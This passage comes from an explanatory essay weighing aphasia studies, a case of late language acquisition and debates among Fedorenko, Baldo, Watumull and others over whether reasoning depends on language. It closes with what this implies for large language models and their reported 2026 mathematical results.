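Adams's evidence on new combinations comes partly from Blissymbols, a system of pictorial signs that people can string together. In 1985 Johannsen-Horbach and colleagues taught some of these signs to four people with global aphasia, and three learned to build correct strings. The researchers suspected that the patients were linking the signs to words they still had in memory. The signs did not help the patient with almost no language left communicate better, which fits that suspicion. Adams replies that the signs are pictures and could be filling slots in the language of thought directly.

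The patients give good evidence that thought doesn't have to run in English, but much weaker evidence that it runs in anything like sentences. Someone could judge the arrest by imagining the scene. Kean and colleagues set out several alternatives for logical reasoning:

- People may build mental models, which are something like simulations of the situation, using visual and spatial imagery and working memory.
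- They may reuse schemas, or stored templates of familiar situations, and fit the new problem into one.
- They may manipulate abstract symbols by rules, as Fodor's theory implies. Kean and colleagues think the most promising version is a probabilistic language of thought, in which thoughts are like small computer programs that can also express how likely something is.

Fedorenko and Varley also suggest why English would be a poor medium for logic. "Every student read a book" doesn't specify whether the students all read the same book, and a reasoner has to know which is meant.

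The brain scans don't yet show which of these formats people use. If people reason with mental models, areas for imagery and working memory should be active. The multiple demand network, which responded to the squares on the grid, also responded when volunteers looked for rules. But this is weak support for mental models, because the network responds to so many difficult tasks. It also did not respond more to the harder syllogisms. Induction and deduction engaged different areas, so they may not share a format. Kean and colleagues leave open whether the areas differed because the problems had different content or because they required different mental operations.

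## How the conclusion has been contested and applied to AI

Language might still help people reason, whatever format they think in. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Juliana Baldo and colleagues argue that it does. They study large groups of stroke patients rather than single cases and think patients like Varley's are the wrong people to test.

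### Reasoning in large groups of patients

Baldo and colleagues reviewed the records of 60 people who had each had one stroke, in the left half of the brain, at least six months earlier. Of these, 37 had aphasia and 23 didn't. All had taken the picture-arrangement test on which S.A. did so well, as well as two tests that require careful looking but less reasoning. In one, they had to spot what was missing from a drawing, such as a number on a keypad, and in the other they had to match faces.

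The team also analysed the card-sorting scores of 81 patients, 46 of them with aphasia. Each card shows one to four shapes, and the patient matches it to one of four key cards. The examiner does not explain the matching rule, says only whether each match is right, and occasionally changes the rule without warning.

| Test | With aphasia | Without aphasia | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
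| Putting pictures in order | 34.8% | 60.8% | Yes |
| Spotting what is missing | 49.0% | 68.5% | No |
| Matching faces | 81% | 84% | No |
| Card sorting (categories completed, out of 6) | 2.6 | 4.4 | Yes |

The last column allows for differences in age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damaged area.

Patients who understood speech better also did better at card sorting (r = 0.46). Comprehension accounted for about a fifth of the variation that remained after the adjustments, while fluency, naming and repetition had no reliable link with success. Seven people had very poor comprehension, most of them with Wernicke's aphasia, in which people may speak fluently but make little sense. None of the seven completed more than one category, but six completed one, so those six had probably understood what to do.

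The picture tests are weaker evidence. The gap between the groups was 26 points for putting pictures in order and about 20 for spotting what was missing. The team tested each gap separately and did not report whether one was reliably larger than the other. By the published norms for their ages, seven of the 37 people with aphasia were impaired at spotting what was missing and only five at ordering the pictures, which fits poorly with the claim that aphasia is associated with poor reasoning in particular.

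### Which patients are the right test?

Baldo and colleagues object that Varley's patients had not lost enough language. The men still knew many words, so they may also have kept their inner speech. Many people who have trouble producing language seem to keep it. Baldo's team cites Fama and colleagues (2014), who found that 82 per cent of such patients reported hearing the right word in their heads but being unable to say it. By this argument, researchers should test people who can neither understand simple language nor produce anything meaningful.

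Baldo's team agrees with Fedorenko and Varley that reasoning can survive without grammar, and many of the agrammatic patients in its groups reasoned well too. The team claims only that language "facilitates" reasoning, which is compatible with some people reasoning without it.

Baldo's team also objected that the earlier case studies mostly tested the understanding of false beliefs rather than problem-solving. P.H., who did very well on false-belief tasks, did very badly at card sorting. The later work with S.A. and G.S. largely resolves this objection, because finding number rules and solving matrix puzzles both require difficult problem-solving. It doesn't resolve the objection about words, at least for S.A., who still understood many of them.

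### Damage to neighbouring areas

Kean and colleagues give more weight to a single dissociation than to correlations like Baldo's, which could arise just because strokes damaged neighbouring language and reasoning areas together.

Baldo's adjustment for lesion size doesn't rule this out, because two lesions of the same size can be in different places, and only one may include tissue that people use for switching between rules. The adjustment was still necessary, since the people with aphasia in the picture tests had lost about four times as much brain tissue as those without. The face-matching scores don't rule out this possibility either. They suggest that the patients had no general mental decline, but damage to a reasoning area could also leave face matching intact.

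Baldo's group has better evidence about the location of the damage. In 2010 they found that poor scores on relational matrix puzzles, where people have to work out how the shapes are related, were associated with damage to the back of the left temporal lobe, an important language area. The multiple demand network is in the frontal and parietal lobes, so damage to it isn't an obvious explanation for the poor scores. But Baldo's group warns that separate networks for language and reasoning might overlap in the damaged tissue.

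*The language network is not engaged in object categorization* illustrates how a correlation across patients can mislead. Yael Benn and colleagues tested the idea that having a word such as "yellow" in mind helps people ignore everything about a lemon except its colour. Five men with aphasia and severe naming problems looked at pictures one at a time and decided whether each belonged to a category, such as animals or yellow things. Healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease did the same task.

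Across all the participants, those who named more pictures categorized more accurately. But the two men with the worst naming scores, one and four out of 60, were the best of the five at categorizing. They got 91 to 96 per cent right, within the normal range. The other three named five, nine and eleven pictures and got 77 to 91 per cent right. Benn and colleagues suspect that these three also had damage to areas for cognitive control, but they didn't compare the men's lesions with maps of those areas.

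This supports the general point about correlations, but it is a poor test of Baldo's claim. An experimenter read the categories aloud, so the two successful men must have understood a fair number of words. And Baldo's team found no reliable link between naming and reasoning.

Baldo and colleagues' own data contain a more relevant exception. One person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70 per cent at putting pictures in order, well above the average for the stroke patients without aphasia. The team found no such exception in card sorting, but the critical group had only seven people, which may have been too few to include one. Kean and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but it would be much more convincing if a patient who understood hardly any words still solved their puzzles.

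### Chelsea, who grew up without language

Baldo's team also studied a woman they call Chelsea, who had no known brain damage. She was deaf from birth and grew up in a rural area, where her family communicated with her through gestures and mime. She had no language or schooling until she was 32, when she got hearing aids and lessons in spoken and signed English. She learned many words but very little grammar, and produced sentences such as "The frogs are the boy holding."

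Between the ages of 32 and 41, Chelsea repeatedly took tests that required no speech. On a children's matrix test, she solved every item that only involved completing a visual pattern, but 20 per cent of those that involved relations between shapes. She always scored in the impaired range on putting pictures in order, but she scored average or better at spotting what was missing from a drawing, doing jigsaws and copying patterns with blocks.

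Baldo's team doubts that a lack of schooling explains Chelsea's low reasoning scores, because it should have lowered all her scores, and because her parents, who had sixth- and ninth-grade educations, did well on the reasoning tests. But they had still spent years in school, which Chelsea never attended. She had also missed three decades of explanations, stories and arguments. Her low scores could therefore come from lacking a language to think in or from lacking what other people learn through language.

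Chelsea and S.A. both knew many words and had little grammar, but he excelled at matrix puzzles and she failed at them. If knowing words were enough to support reasoning in an adult, Chelsea's scores should have improved as her vocabulary grew, yet they stayed low. One difference is that S.A. grew up with language. Chelsea's case therefore fits better with the idea that language helps people *learn* to reason than with the idea that adults reason in it. But hers is only one case, and her mother's viral illness during pregnancy could have affected more than Chelsea's hearing, although her own brain scans looked normal.

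Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf children who spend years with little or no access to language. These children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build chains of cause and effect, though some of their reasoning develops late. This suggests that language isn't essential for learning to reason, but the delays mean it may still help.

### Is language mainly for communication?

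In the same 2024 *Nature* article, Fedorenko and colleagues went further than the 2016 review and argued that language is mainly a tool for communication. They added evidence of the reverse dissociation, fluent language with impaired thinking. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome may have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language. Schizophrenia can impair reasoning but leave language largely intact.

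These cases show that language isn't *sufficient* for good reasoning, but reasoning could still require language along with other things. The claim that it doesn't require language therefore rests mostly on the evidence from aphasia.

The rest of the argument is about how languages are built. Common words tend to be short. Across 37 languages, words that depend on each other are closer together in real sentences than in scrambled ones, which makes real sentences easier to produce and understand. Chomsky has argued that a system for communication shouldn't be as ambiguous as language is. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity is useful, because speakers can reuse short words and leave out whatever listeners can work out from context. They think ambiguity is a bigger problem for Chomsky, since people's own thoughts don't seem ambiguous to them.

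This is good evidence that the demands of communication have shaped languages, but much weaker evidence that people don't also think in them. Written numerals, for example, are good both for sending figures to someone else and for doing sums. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves note that the two proposed functions are not mutually exclusive.

Watumull (2024) defends a view close to Chomsky's in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*. He complains that the *Nature* article never defines language or thought. This is unfair, because the article describes thought as knowledge of the world and the ability to reason with it, and language as what lets people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words.

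Watumull's better argument uses Chomsky's distinction between competence (what a person knows about their language) and performance (how they use it). Someone can lose the ability to read without losing their knowledge of English. In the same way, Watumull argues, people with aphasia may have lost only the use of a capacity that still structures their thoughts. The case of S.O. gives this some support, because he could judge whether written sentences were grammatical even though he couldn't work out who did what to whom. But the argument doesn't explain the brain scans of healthy volunteers, who have both competence and performance but whose language areas still respond little to most kinds of reasoning.

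Watumull can reply that by "language" he means a general ability to combine symbols into larger structures, which also operates in music and mathematics, rather than what these brain areas do. Language in this broad sense might well underlie all thought, but that claim is close to Fodor's language of thought, which Fedorenko and Varley's evidence doesn't rule out. Watumull also holds that no experiment could overturn what introspection reveals about putting thoughts into words. Yet when people report having no inner voice, he says that introspection is fallible and that they may be using language unconsciously, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against his position.

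Guy Dove, a philosopher at the University of Louisville, makes a more modest objection. He told The New York Times that people thinking about democracy might rehearse conversations about it, and that language can be "an enhancement" even though thought doesn't require it. Arithmetic and matrix puzzles are a poor test of this idea, because people may use language to think about politics or ethics even if they don't use it to find the next shape in a pattern.

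### Language models

Large language models learn from text, so researchers asked whether they learn to think or only to write. In 2023, Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and colleagues distinguished a model's command of language from its ability to reason. Mahowald, a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, later told The New York Times that programs like ChatGPT might be starting to mimic the brain's language network while falling short on reasoning.

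Benjamin Riley drew a stronger conclusion in "Large Language Mistake", a 2025 essay for The Verge. He wrote that "human thinking is largely independent of human language" (quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*). He saw little reason to believe that better models of language would match human intelligence, and expected AI only to remix what people already knew.

In *The Larger Language Mistake*, the blogger rollofthedice2 replied that Fedorenko and colleagues describe language as *reflecting* human thought. If it does, text contains much information about how people reason, and a model could learn from it. This seems right, since S.A.'s case shows that a human brain can reason without grammar but isn't evidence about what a different kind of system can learn from text.

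Mathematical results from 2026 also count against Riley. In July 2026, Kean and colleagues still cited studies of unreliable reasoning by language models. That October, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are to solve. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model found the core algorithm with no human input, which is hard to call remixing.

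Riley's narrower claim, that more text alone won't be enough, could still be true. Developers also train leading models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers, so the models' success doesn't show what training on text alone can achieve. It also doesn't show that humans think in language. Kean and colleagues leave open whether any capable system would separate language from logic, or whether the human brain does so by an accident of evolution. They suggest using neural networks to find out.
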